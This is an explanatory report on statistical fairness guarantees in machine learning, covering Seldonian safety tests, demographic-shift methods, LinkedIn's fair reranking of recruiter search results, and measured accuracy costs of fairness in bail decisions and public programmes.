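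Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm splits the data into two parts. The regression version uses 20% of the records to choose a candidate model and 80% to test it. Using only the first part, the algorithm looks for the most accurate model that it predicts will pass a safety test on the second. The test calculates an upper bound on how large the true gap could plausibly be. If that bound is within the tolerance, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

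Suppose the invented lender's candidate model approves 60% of group A and 57% of group B in the test data, an observed gap of 0.03. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the observed rate in a group of n people differs from the true rate by at most √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the population looks like. Setting α to 0.025 for each group makes both limits hold at once with at least 95% probability.

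With 1,000 people per group, each rate could be off by 0.047, so the true gap could be as large as 0.03 + 0.047 + 0.047, or about 0.124. That exceeds the tolerance of 0.10, so the lender gets no model. With 10,000 people per group, each rate could be off by only 0.015. The upper bound falls to about 0.060, and the same candidate passes. Thomas and colleagues pair people from the two groups and bound the differences directly, which gives slightly lower bounds (0.116 and 0.057) but the same results.

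The number of people needed rises steeply as the candidate's observed gap approaches the limit. A gap of 0.03 would require about 1,800 people per group, and a gap of 0.08 about 22,000.

Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative bounds because it requires almost no assumptions about the data. Thomas and colleagues also built "quasi-Seldonian" versions that use Student's t-test, which requires averages to be roughly normally distributed, so their 95% confidence level is only approximate. For the lender's 1,000 people per group, a t-test would put the upper bound at about 0.073, so the model would pass. In a simulated hiring task, the Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 records to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed around 10,000. Most practical uses therefore depend on the t-test version.

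The 95% applies to the algorithm, not to the particular model it returns. If the lender could collect many datasets and run the algorithm on each, at most 5% of the runs would return a model that breaks the condition. But if every candidate broke the condition slightly, the test might still pass a few by chance, and every model the lender received would be unfair.

The lender also gets only one attempt per set of test data. If it kept adjusting a rejected model and testing it on the same records, a version would probably pass by luck. The mathematics can't prevent a team under deadline pressure from doing this, so an outsider relying on the guarantee would need to know how many attempts the team made.

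### The student-grade experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms on the records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. They first predicted each student's average grade over three semesters, on a 0 to 4 scale, from nine entrance exam scores. They defined unfairness as a difference of more than 0.05 grade points between the average prediction errors for men and women, and allowed a 5% probability of failure.

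Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with differences of 0.27 or 0.28. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the difference between 0.01 and 0.03, with slightly larger squared errors overall. A penalty method reduced the difference to 0.04 at one weight but left it at 0.26 at a tenth of that weight. Careful tuning could therefore bring the penalty method close to the quasi-Seldonian versions on average, but even the better weight seemed likely to exceed the limit more than 5% of the time.

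The quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned a model in all 43,303 runs. Each run left out just one student, so the runs used almost the same data and are weaker evidence than 43,303 independent runs would be.

The second task, predicting whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, is a better test of reliability. Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials at each of many sample sizes and imposed five conditions, one at a time:

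| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Rates of positive predictions differ by at most 15 points |
| Disparate impact | The lower rate is at least 80% of the higher |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rates differ by at most 20 points |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates differ by at most 20 points |
| Equalized odds | The two error-rate gaps add up to at most 35 points |

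Ordinary algorithms typically violated the fairness conditions at every sample size. Two fairness methods without a safety test, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often violated them when trained on small samples, even for the definitions they were designed to enforce. The Seldonian algorithms violated each condition in fewer than 5% of trials. Trials that ended in "no solution found" counted as fair, so on small samples this low rate came partly from returning no model.

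Thomas and colleagues plot the accuracy loss instead of giving a single figure. They acknowledge that accuracy was low in some cases, but with enough data it was comparable to that of the best alternatives, which were often unfair. However, the researchers used loose limits, which they chose only for illustration. A 15-point gap would exceed the limits set by at least 14 of the 18 lay participants in *EARN Fairness*. The experiment is good evidence that the test works, but it provides little evidence of how much accuracy is lost under a strict guarantee.

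Seldonian ML, which develops a software toolkit for these algorithms, later repeated the experiment in its *Tutorial E*. A newer version of Fairlearn achieved near-optimal accuracy with almost any amount of data but still broke the fairness conditions. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data and was the only one that always satisfied them. A practitioner with few records would have had to choose between an accurate model with no assurance of fairness and an algorithm that often returned no model.

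### What the assurance costs in accuracy

To pass the test, a candidate model must be well inside the tolerance, and this extra margin lowers accuracy further. Cutting the invented lender's gap to ten points lowered accuracy by half a point, and each further point lowered it by another 0.2. With 10,000 people per group in the test data, Hoeffding's inequality adds about three points to the observed gap, so the lender must aim for a gap of seven points to promise one of at most ten. This raises its accuracy loss from 0.5 points to about 1.1.

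With 1,000 people per group, the margin is more than nine points, so the lender would have to bring the observed gap below one point. That would lower accuracy by about 2.4 points, compared with 2.5 for exact parity. An operator with little data can therefore lose nearly as much accuracy from a cautious guarantee of a loose limit as from full equality. With 100,000 people per group, the guarantee would lower accuracy by only about 0.7 points.

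Recent measurements suggest that better methods can keep this loss of accuracy low. *CERBO* (2026) guarantees that a requested share of rejected people have recourse, meaning a change they could make that would reverse the decision, rather than guaranteeing equality between groups. Across six datasets, its median accuracy loss was 0.17 points, against 0.66 for a competing method. Only 0.4% of its guarantees failed, although the allowed rate was 10%, so it lost little accuracy despite being far more conservative than required. However, these medians cover only the settings in which both methods could give a guarantee, so they exclude cases where either method gave none.

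### What a passed test leaves open

The safety test compares only the groups that the practitioner names. A model that passes for men and women may still treat Black women much worse than everyone else. Naming more groups makes the test harder to pass, because each group is smaller and there are more estimates that could be wrong. If the lender used Hoeffding's inequality to compare ten groups of 1,000 people each, the margin would be about 11 points. No model could then meet a ten-point tolerance, even if the observed approval rates were identical.

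Wrong labels also leave a gap in the protection. If the records list late payers in group B as defaulters, a guarantee of equal opportunity would leave them out, and the safety test could not identify them. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it compares approvals without using the labels. But label errors could still lead the lender to approve the wrong people within each group.

The guarantee also covers only the model's output, not how people use it. Loan officers may override the model more often for one group, or another department may use its scores for a different purpose. Some newer methods address part of this problem. An organisation may convert raw records into compact numerical summaries, called representations, that other teams use to train their own models. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo,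 Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to guarantee a limit on the demographic parity gap for every model trained on such representations.

Their method, FRG, trains an adversary, a model that tries to guess people's group from the representation. They proved that the best possible adversary also produces the largest possible gap. If its gap stays within the tolerance on held-out data, every other model's should too. In practice, though, the adversary FRG trains is only approximately the best, so it doesn't fully meet the proof's requirement. The guarantee also no longer holds if a team adds information from elsewhere, such as postcodes.

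On three datasets, FRG kept the gap within the chosen limit at least 90% of the time, as intended, and returned a model in at least 90% of runs. It tended to predict better than the other methods that reliably met the limit. Each setting had only 20 runs, though, so a method with a true failure rate of 20% would still have about a 20% chance of meeting the 90% target by failing no more than twice.

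Several of the six rival methods met the limit on the tuning data but often broke it on new data. Even a team that wants only a partial improvement therefore has a strong reason to run some kind of held-out test, since the improvement may be smaller in use than the team reports.

### When the population changes

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the training data. Suppose that 20% of the lender's applicants in each group are self-employed. The model approves 60% of group A whether or not they are self-employed, but in group B it approves 63% of employees and 33% of self-employed people. Group B's overall rate is 57%, so the gap is 3 percentage points. If self-employment rises to 50% in both groups, group B's rate falls to 48% and the gap grows to 12 percentage points, although the lender hasn't changed anything.

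Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) extended the safety test to changes of this kind in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. The practitioner gives their algorithms, called Shifty, the future mix of the population or a range that will contain it. The test then reweights the held-out records to match. In the lender's case, each self-employed person would count 2.5 times and each employee 0.625 times, so the 12-point gap would appear in the test before it happened in practice. Given a range, Shifty uses the worst mix within it.

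A wider range covers more possible futures but is harder to satisfy. If the lender allowed for self-employment of up to 40%, the worst-case gap would be nine points before accounting for sampling error. With 10,000 people per group, a Hoeffding margin would raise the bound above ten points, and the lender would get no model.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census records and the Brazilian student data. When the population shifted, earlier methods sometimes broke the fairness conditions, but Shifty did not. They also reported no loss of accuracy when there was enough training data. Two other teams confirmed the fairness guarantee but were less sure about the accuracy result. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in a replication with the same title, could not verify that Shifty lost no accuracy. They explain in their slides that Shifty and the methods they compared it with used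 different classifiers and optimisation methods, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

*A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"* (2023), by the second team, Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues, also tried a new dataset and a different classifier, and Shifty never returned an unfair model. According to the notes published with the team's code, Shifty was about 3% less accurate than other fairness methods. The team considered this minor, but it could be more than the "small" loss that most of the Dutch health researchers would accept. They also did not find enough evidence that adding data prevents Shifty from returning no solution.

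Shifty covers changes in the mix of people, provided that people of each type stay the same. It would not cover a recession that made self-employed borrowers less likely to repay. Whether a guarantee still holds after that kind of change depends partly on the fairness definition. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a hospital whose model satisfied equalized odds in 2019, before a disease became more common in one group. If sick and healthy patients each still resemble their earlier counterparts, the error rates don't change and the model still satisfies equalized odds exactly.

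Demographic parity can drift under the same conditions. At the invented lender's original cut-off, the model approves 62% of group B's repayers and 16.5% of its defaulters. If the share of group B who would repay fell from 51.5% to 41.5%, the group's approval rate would fall from 40% to about 35%, and the gap with group A would grow from 20 points to nearly 25. An operator that expects outcome rates to change may therefore find equalized odds easier to maintain than demographic parity, though this relies on the strong assumption that repayers and defaulters look the same as before.

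Such changes happen within a few years. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) applies income classifiers trained on 2014 data from US states to 2018 data, and shows that the gap in positive predictions may widen while accuracy falls. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define fairness as stability under changes in group composition. Their guarantees hold across a range of compositions, so the operator need not know which one it will face. Operators still need to keep measuring the gap after launch, because they can always be wrong about which changes to expect.

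### What happens after "no solution found"

Thomas and colleagues anticipate the objection that many organisations have too little data for a guarantee. They reply that a shortage of data does not force anyone to use a method without assurances, and that an operator can usually keep whatever it was using before. This is persuasive when the earlier system is acceptable, or when a new model would put people who are currently safe at risk.

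The argument for returning no model is less persuasive for a lender whose present model has a 20-point gap. The algorithm counts "no solution found" as fair by definition, but the lender's applicants would still face the old model. A candidate that halved the gap might fail a test with a ten-point limit, and rejecting it would leave group B worse off than accepting it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also points out that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained. An operator that buys a model could run a safety test on it, but could not repair it if it failed.

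The framework also allows a weaker guarantee. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Thomas and colleagues required 95% confidence only that a new insulin policy would not make low blood sugar more common than under the existing policy. A lender could likewise require 95% confidence that a new model's gap is smaller than the current model's. With 1,000 people per group, an observed gap of ten points has a Hoeffding upper bound of about 19.4 points, so the new model would narrowly pass if the lender knew its current gap was 20 points.

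## How LinkedIn chose a fair ranking method for recruiter search

A search engine, unlike a lender making promises about future applicants, can count the people in each list of results and reorder them before anyone sees the list. LinkedIn did this in Recruiter, which employers use to search its members for people to hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes four ways of reordering the results and a live experiment with the simplest one. LinkedIn then deployed that method, even though another had a stronger guarantee.

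LinkedIn had a lot to lose if recruiters disliked the new lists, because its recruitment business brought in around 65% of annual revenue, according to Geyik, Guo and colleagues (2018) in *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn*. Its matching algorithms also had a known problem. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021), they ranked people partly by how likely each person was to apply for a job or answer a recruiter, and they referred more men than women because men often seek new jobs more aggressively.

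### The target at every position

When a recruiter runs a search, the system finds the members who match the criteria and a model scores them. LinkedIn treats everyone who matches as qualified, and each group's share of these people becomes its target. If 40% of the matching members are women, women should hold about 40% of the first five places, the first 25 and the first 100. If p is a group's target share, its number of people in the first k places should satisfy

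⌊p × k⌋ ≤ number in the first k places ≤ ⌈p × k⌉

where the brackets on the left round down and those on the right round up. A group with a 40% share must have at least one of the first three places and at most two. The rule applies at every k because recruiters pay most attention to the top of a list. Geyik and colleagues regard the minimum as the more important limit, and they call a ranking feasible if every group meets its minimum at every position.

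They describe this target as a rough version of equal opportunity, since qualified people in each group are equally likely to appear near the top. It is rough because matching a search is not the same as being able to do the job. If qualified women tend to list fewer of the skills that recruiters type in, the target for women will be too low, and a list that meets it will still include too few of them.

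### Four ways to reorder a list

All four methods keep each group's candidates in order of score and decide only which group fills the next place.

DetGreedy, short for "deterministic greedy", fills the list from the top. If any groups are about to fall below their minimum, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate among the groups still below their maximum.

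DetCons also considers which group will fall below its minimum soonest. Suppose three groups have targets of 55%, 30% and 15%, and hold five, three and one of the first nine places. No minimum is at risk at position ten, so DetGreedy would choose between the first and third groups by score. DetCons picks the 55% group whatever the scores, because without another candidate that group will fall short at position 11, while the 15% group won't until position 14. DetRelaxed rounds these deadlines up to whole positions, and when several groups share the earliest deadline, it picks the one with the highest-scoring next candidate.

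DetConstSort works down the list one position at a time. Whenever a group's minimum rises by one, it adds that group's next candidate to the end of the list, with the current position as a deadline. The candidate then moves up past lower-scoring candidates, as long as this pushes none of them beyond their deadlines. Geyik and colleagues proved that DetConstSort meets every minimum for any number of groups. The minimums at position k never add up to more than k, so there is always room for the next candidate who is due.

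Geyik and colleagues proved the same for the other three methods with up to three groups. DetGreedy fails only if two groups both need the same position. This cannot happen with two groups, because both would have to be below their exact shares, leaving fewer than k people to fill k places. With three groups, the third would have to hold the surplus, which the maximum keeps below one place. The two short groups could then both need the next position only if their targets added up to more than 100%. With four or more groups, DetGreedy can fail. For DetCons and DetRelaxed, they neither proved that the methods always work nor found a case where they fail.

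### One list, reordered twice

A hypothetical search shows the difference. Ten people match it, with four from group W, four from X, one from Y and one from Z. W and X must each have at least one of the first three places, two of the first five, three of the first eight and all four by the tenth. Y and Z are not guaranteed a place until the tenth.

| Position | Score order | DetGreedy | DetConstSort |
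|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y 0.95 | Y 0.95 | W 0.88 |
| 2 | Z 0.90 | Z 0.90 | W 0.86 |
| 3 | W 0.88 | W 0.88 | X 0.70 |
| 4 | W 0.86 | X 0.70 | W 0.84 |
| 5 | W 0.84 | W 0.86 | X 0.65 |
| 6 | W 0.80 | X 0.65 | Y 0.95 |
| 7 | X 0.70 | W 0.84 | Z 0.90 |
| 8 | X 0.65 | X 0.60 | X 0.60 |
| 9 | X 0.60 | W 0.80 | W 0.80 |
| 10 | X 0.55 | X 0.55 | X 0.55 |

DetGreedy gives the first two places to the two best candidates. W and X are then both due a place at position three, and W gets it because its next candidate has a higher score. X therefore has none of the first three places when it should have one, and only one of the first five when it should have two.

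DetConstSort meets every minimum, but the two best candidates drop to sixth and seventh. Its guarantee covers only the minimums, so it also gives W the first two places even though the maximum is one.

Geyik and colleagues measure ranking quality with NDCG, which gives more weight to scores near the top of the list and equals 1 for pure score order. DetGreedy's list has an NDCG of 0.994 and DetConstSort's has 0.972. The order Y, W, X, W, X, Z, W, X, W, X meets every minimum and maximum with an NDCG of 0.987, so the guarantee accounts for only part of that difference. The rest comes from the way DetConstSort builds its list.

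### Simulations and the live experiment

Geyik and colleagues compared the methods on a million simulated ranking tasks for each number of groups from two to ten. Each task had random target shares and 100 randomly scored candidates per group, from which each method picked and ordered a top 100. DetCons, DetRelaxed and DetConstSort never missed a minimum. DetGreedy missed none with up to three groups, but with more groups it missed minimums at a growing number of positions. DetGreedy clearly had the best ranking quality, and DetConstSort was slightly better than DetCons and DetRelaxed. But scores came from the same distribution for every group, so the simulations don't reproduce a model that systematically scores women lower.

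The live experiment ran for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw lists that DetGreedy had reordered to match the gender shares, and the rest saw the model's original order. The proportion of searches in which every gender met its minimum throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%.

The team also tracked the skew of the worst-represented gender, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its target share. The average over the first 100 places rose from −0.259 to −0.011. Under the paper's definition, which uses natural logarithms, that is a rise from about 77% to 99% of the target share. However, a worked example in the same paper uses base 10, and if the live figures do too, the rise was from about 55% to 97.5%.

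Recruiters sent candidates about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many. The paper reports both changes only as "± 1%", with p-values above 0.5. LinkedIn then extended the reordering to all Recruiter users worldwide.

### Whether LinkedIn gave up a guarantee

Geyik and colleagues chose DetGreedy for LinkedIn's recruiter search because it was simple to implement and because testing several algorithms at once would have made it harder to get enough statistical power. They add that it had the highest ranking quality in the simulations, had good fairness results, and provably meets the minimums for an attribute with up to three values, as gender had in their system. These reasons don't suggest that LinkedIn gave up a guarantee for better rankings. With two groups, DetGreedy always takes the highest-scoring candidate the limits allow, so DetConstSort could not have offered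 a stronger guarantee or put a better candidate first.

The choice would have been harder with more groups. The paper gives an example with nine groups, formed by combining three gender values with three age bands. To protect older women specifically, LinkedIn would have had to accept some missed minimums, use a method with lower ranking quality, or rely on DetCons or DetRelaxed without a proof.

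Even for gender, the theorem's guarantee did not fully hold in the product, and about 5% of searches still missed a minimum somewhere. The proof assumes that a group never runs out of candidates. LinkedIn's system ranks people in two stages and passes only some of them to the second, so a group may sometimes have run short. DetConstSort relies on the same assumption and would probably have failed on many of the same searches. The system also uses inferred gender, so a list can meet every minimum according to those inferences and still miss one when people's actual gender is counted.

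Accepted messages are a useful test of how much reordering harmed the results. The original ranking favoured people who were likely to reply, so if reordering had done much damage, accepted messages should have fallen. They didn't, perhaps because large searches have many candidates with similar scores. The next woman in line is then often nearly as good a match as the man she replaces, whereas the invented lender soon ran out of such close substitutes.

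But the test could have missed smaller or slower losses. A third of the searches were already representative, and with two groups DetGreedy leaves such lists unchanged. If messages were spread evenly across searches, a 1% average fall would mean about 1.5% in the searches that changed. Recruiters may also contact the same number of people regardless of who is at the top, and three weeks is too short to see whether the people they contacted were hired and did well. The experiment is good evidence that fair lists did not put recruiters off, but much weaker evidence about the quality of hires.

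### What auditors and LinkedIn have reported since

*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) found much larger gaps than LinkedIn had found. The researchers ran 78 searches through Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product, and collected data on about 26,000 candidates, whose gender they inferred mainly from first names. In job-specific searches where they could see most of the list, women nearly always had less than their share of the first 25 places. The average skew was −0.360 over the first 25 places and −0.213 over the first 100, which means women had about 70% and 81% of their target share.

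The exact figures are uncertain because Recruiter Lite hides the details of people too far from the user's own network. At least 34 of the 72 searches behind the averages were general ones, such as "architect", and the auditors could not see the whole pool for these. The gap at the top is more certain, because it also appeared in 12 searches with less than 1% of candidates missing.

These results are hard to reconcile with DetGreedy. In a search where 40% of candidates are women, DetGreedy would put at least ten women in the first 25, while 70% of that target would be only seven. Either LinkedIn had changed its method, as Behzad and colleagues acknowledge it may have, or it was matching the gender shares in a different candidate pool from the one they saw. They conclude that LinkedIn probably still adjusts for gender, because the gap shrinks further down the list. The shrinking gap is weak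 evidence, since it has to shrink as the list approaches the full pool. One of their searches returned only 111 people, so the first 100 places covered 90% of them.

The auditors also repeated searches over five days and found that women dropped out of the first 25 and first 50 places more often than men, by about seven percentage points. The 2019 target does not address this problem, because a list can have the right share of women every day while individual women stay visible for less time than men.

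LinkedIn has recently tested for bias by race and ethnicity. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report low bias in an unnamed system that ranks members. They looked for cases where a person turned out to be a better match than someone from another group ranked just above them, and found no statistically significant sign of this in the top six ranks. The test checks only the order of people already in the list, so a system could pass it with very few Black or Hispanic members near the top.

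Reordering by race would also conflict with the privacy rules behind that test. DetGreedy requires a group label for every candidate, but Osoba and colleagues avoid assigning a race to anyone. They instead estimate probabilities from surnames and locations and encrypt them. LinkedIn also uses six racial and ethnic categories in this work, more than DetGreedy's proof covers.

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) sets predictive parity as the default AI fairness standard for recruiter search, in place of representative lists. Predictive parity means that people with the same score should have equally good outcomes whatever their group. The paper classes the 2019 reordering as a "product equity" measure, a separate decision about what the product should achieve. Part of the reasoning is that AI practitioners often lack the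 context to make consequential fairness trade-offs and should not have to make them.

Some product equity measures leave the decision to recruiters. In 2022, LinkedIn introduced "Diversity Nudges", which alert recruiters to a gender imbalance in their results and suggest changes to the search filters (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*). Behzad and colleagues saw none in their searches. Ignoring a nudge has almost no downside for a recruiter, but nudges also don't guarantee anything about who appears in the list.

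## Measured accuracy costs in bail decisions and public programmes

LinkedIn could reorder its lists with little visible loss, but a court or public agency may have fewer close substitutes to choose from, and its mistakes can do more harm. Two teams measured the losses from making such decisions fairer and got very different results. In Florida bail data, equal detention rates for Black and white defendants came with an estimated 9% more violent crime by those released. In four public programmes, closing large gaps between groups changed precision by no more than one percentage point.

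### Bail decisions in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, modelled a court that weighs violent crime against the harm of detention. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released. Let c be the social and economic cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. For each defendant the court chooses D = 1 (detain) or D = 0 (release), so as to maximise the average of

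D × (p − c)

If c is 0.2, the court should be willing to detain up to five people to prevent one violent crime. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is at least c, regardless of race.

The researchers then added one of three constraints:

- Demographic parity: the court detains the same share of each racial group.
- Conditional statistical parity: the court detains the same share of each group among people with a similar number of prior convictions (none, 1–2, 3–4, or 5 or more).
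- Predictive equality: among people who would not commit a violent crime, the court detains the same share of each group, so false positive rates are equal.

They proved that the best rule under each constraint still uses risk cut-offs, but the cut-offs differ by race. A small example illustrates the reasoning for predictive equality, the hardest case to prove. Suppose a rule detains ten people with a 10% risk of violent crime and releases people of the same race with a 50% risk. Releasing the ten frees nine people who would have done no harm. The court can then detain 18 of the higher-risk people, nine of whom would have done no harm, without changing the false positive rate. It now prevents nine violent crimes instead of one. Any rule that detains lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk people of the same race can be improved in this way.

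Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the accuracy lost to fairness guarantees using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica compiled for its COMPAS investigation. They trained a new risk model without race and compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. The rule based only on safety detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

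| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Predictive equality | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means that the safety-only rule would have released the person. Each rule detains 300 of every 1,000 defendants. Under demographic parity, those 300 include 51 whom the safety-only rule would have released, and 51 higher-risk defendants go free in their place. The constraint therefore harms some defendants as well as some victims of crime.

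The team did not estimate how much a partial improvement would raise violent crime. By the coin-toss argument used earlier for the lender, however, halving the 22-point gap in detention rates need not raise it by more than about 4.5%, and the best rule may raise it by considerably less.

These estimates come from past records and depend on several choices. The 4% figure for conditional statistical parity depends on treating only prior convictions as a legitimate reason for different detention rates. If every factor in the model counted as legitimate, the constraint would change nothing. The researchers also counted arrests, which can reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes, although they argue that this matters less for violent offences than for minor ones. Their measure leaves out any long-term effect of detention.

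They see a case for a single cut-off because it holds every defendant to the same standard, but they also show how someone could abuse it. Suppose 20% of each racial group would reoffend and the court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. A dishonest designer could sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, while giving every white defendant the average score of 20%. The scores would be correct on average for both groups, but the court would detain only Black defendants.

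### Four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that offer help or inspections to a limited number of people or places. Three came from their work with government agencies. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom projects. In each programme, a model ranks the candidates by risk, and those ranked highest are selected.

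Performance here means precision, and fairness means equal opportunity, which requires a programme to reach the same share of true cases in each group. Before any correction, every programme fell well short of this. Among people who would return to jail, the Johnson County, Kansas, model reached white people at a rate about 50% higher than non-white people. The largest disparity, in El Salvador, was around 250%. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) reports disparities of 30% to 100% for the same four problems, so the size of the original gaps is uncertain.

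The correction sets a separate cut-off for each group while keeping the total number of places fixed. It starts with a past cohort whose outcomes the agency already knows. For each person, the method calculates what share of their group's true cases the programme would reach if it worked down that group's ranking and stopped at them. It then sorts everyone by that share, takes as many people as there are places, and counts how many come from each group. The next year, the programme picks that number of people from each group, choosing those with the highest scores.

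In an invented example, an outreach programme has 500 places. Last year's 500 highest scores belonged to 380 white people and 120 Black people, and 60% of each group went back to jail. The list therefore included 228 of the 600 white people who went back (38%), but only 72 of the 300 Black people who did (24%). Moving 60 places from the lowest-scoring white people on the list to the highest-scoring Black people not on it would remove 30 people who went back to jail and add 27. The programme would then reach 198 of the 600 white people and 99 of the 300 Black people who went back, or 33% of each group. In total, it would reach 297 people who went back to jail instead of 300, and precision would fall from 60% to 59.4%.

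The real results were similar. Rodolfa and colleagues chose the cut-offs on one year's or season's data and tested them on later data, repeating this for five to ten periods in each setting.

| Programme | Number selected | Groups compared | Base rate | p-value for the change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people released from jail, Johnson County | 500 people | White and non-white | 12% | 0.84 |
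| Housing safety inspections, San Jose, California | 500 properties | Higher- and lower-income areas | 43% | 0.47 |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Over-age for their grade, and others | 25% | 0.71 |
| Help for crowdfunding projects, DonorsChoose | 1,000 projects | Higher- and lower-poverty schools | 24% | 0.83 |

Precision differed by at most one percentage point in every setting. High p-values from so few periods cannot prove that no precision was lost, so the one-point figure is more useful. It amounts to at most five of the 500 people in Johnson County, ten of the 1,000 projects, or 100 of the 10,000 students. Ghani's slides on the same research, *Do we have to sacrifice accuracy in order to be fair?*, include a "policy menu" that lists the additional cost of equality or equity as 2%.

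The fairness gains largely carried over to later data. In Johnson County, the uncorrected models reached white people in need at a rate 40% to 100% higher than the rate for Black people, and the corrected models brought the two rates close together. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of the population studied, varied much more between periods. The method aims for exact equality on past data, but it provides no confidence level that the gap will be small in the next period. A county that wanted a guarantee would still need something like a Seldonian safety test, and it might not have enough data on its smallest group to pass.

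### Why the answers differ

Part of the difference comes from the units. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reported a percentage increase in crime by released defendants, while Rodolfa and colleagues reported percentage points of precision. The court releases 700 of every 1,000 defendants. Suppose that 80 of them would commit a violent crime under the safety-only rule. A 9% increase would then mean about seven more people. Because the court detains 300 people either way, it would also detain about seven fewer people who would have committed a violent crime, and its precision would fall by 2.4 points. On the same assumption, conditional statistical parity would lower precision by 1.1 points, slightly more than the largest change in the public programmes. The percentage increase in crime is arguably the better measure for bail, because each additional crime has a victim, but it makes the loss of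 accuracy look larger.

The rest depends on who changes places. When the number of places is fixed,

loss of precision = share of places that change hands × difference in average risk between the people who lose a place and the people who gain one

In the invented programme, 12% of places went to different people, whose average risk was five points lower, so precision fell by 0.6 points. Suppose instead that only a quarter of the next Black people in line went back to jail. The programme would have to move 84 places to equalise the two rates, and it would reach 279 people in need. Precision would fall to 55.8%, a loss seven times as large. When risk drops steeply below the cut-off, the programme therefore has to move more places, and each move lowers precision more. When many people close to the cut-off have similar risks, a small shift is enough to equalise the rates.

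The bail study also fixed the number of people detained, so a fixed number of places does not by itself explain the programmes' low cost. The programmes also select a smaller share of people or properties. The bail rules detain 30% of defendants, while San Jose's list covers about 11% of the city's 4,500 properties and El Salvador's covers about 3% of some 300,000 students a year. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity keeps the cost low because true cases are common just above and just below a high cut-off. But when they varied the number of places in Johnson County, precision barely changed at any size, so their test does not show the cost rising as a programme expands. They also expect higher costs wherever a model predicts much less well for one group than for another.

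The fairness definitions differ too. Equal opportunity lets a programme select groups at different rates if their needs differ, whereas demographic parity does not. Even within Broward County, changing the definition cut the estimated increase in crime from 9% to 4%. The bail researchers did not test equal opportunity, and the public-programme researchers did not test demographic parity, so comparing their results cannot separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the setting. Testing both definitions on both datasets would be a fairly easy way to find out.

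### Fairness within a margin of error

Both teams required exact equality when they set their cut-offs. Bell and colleagues instead allow a margin of error. This creates what they call a "fairness region", the set of error rates for one group that would let another group come within the margin on every measure.

The region is easiest to see when the measures are the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy. If two groups have the same error rates but base rates that differ by ε, their accuracies differ by

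ε × (false positive rate − false negative rate)

The operator can tolerate an accuracy gap of γ and can also shift the second group's two error rates by up to γ each, which closes up to another γ of the gap. All three measures can therefore stay within the margin as long as the false positive and false negative rates are no more than 2γ/ε apart. On a square chart with one error rate on each axis, the pairs of rates that meet this condition form a band around the diagonal, and the formula given earlier is the area of that band.

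If two groups have base rates of 30% and 50% and the margin is five points, a group's false positive and false negative rates can be up to 50 points apart. For example, if the first group has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 60%, its accuracy is 68%. With the same error rates, the second group's accuracy would be 60%, and the eight-point gap would exceed the margin. If the second group's error rates were instead 15% and 55%, its accuracy would be 65%, and all three measures would be within five points of the first group's. The band of permitted error rates covers 75% of the square of possible false positive and false negative rates. It would shrink to 36% with a two-point margin and cover the whole square with a ten-point margin.

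A large region can still contain few useful models. Random guessing gives error rates that add up to 100%, and in exactly half of the band the total is higher than that. An operator would never use the systems in that half, even if their errors were spread evenly across groups, because they do worse than guessing.

Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets, covering Ukrainian exams, Portuguese students, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and the US census. They replaced accuracy with precision, which matters more when places are limited. For each list size, they used a solver to check whether any set of people would meet all three fairness limits while 30% of the selections were wrong. In 29 of 32 combinations of prediction task and group, such a set existed for at least one list size.

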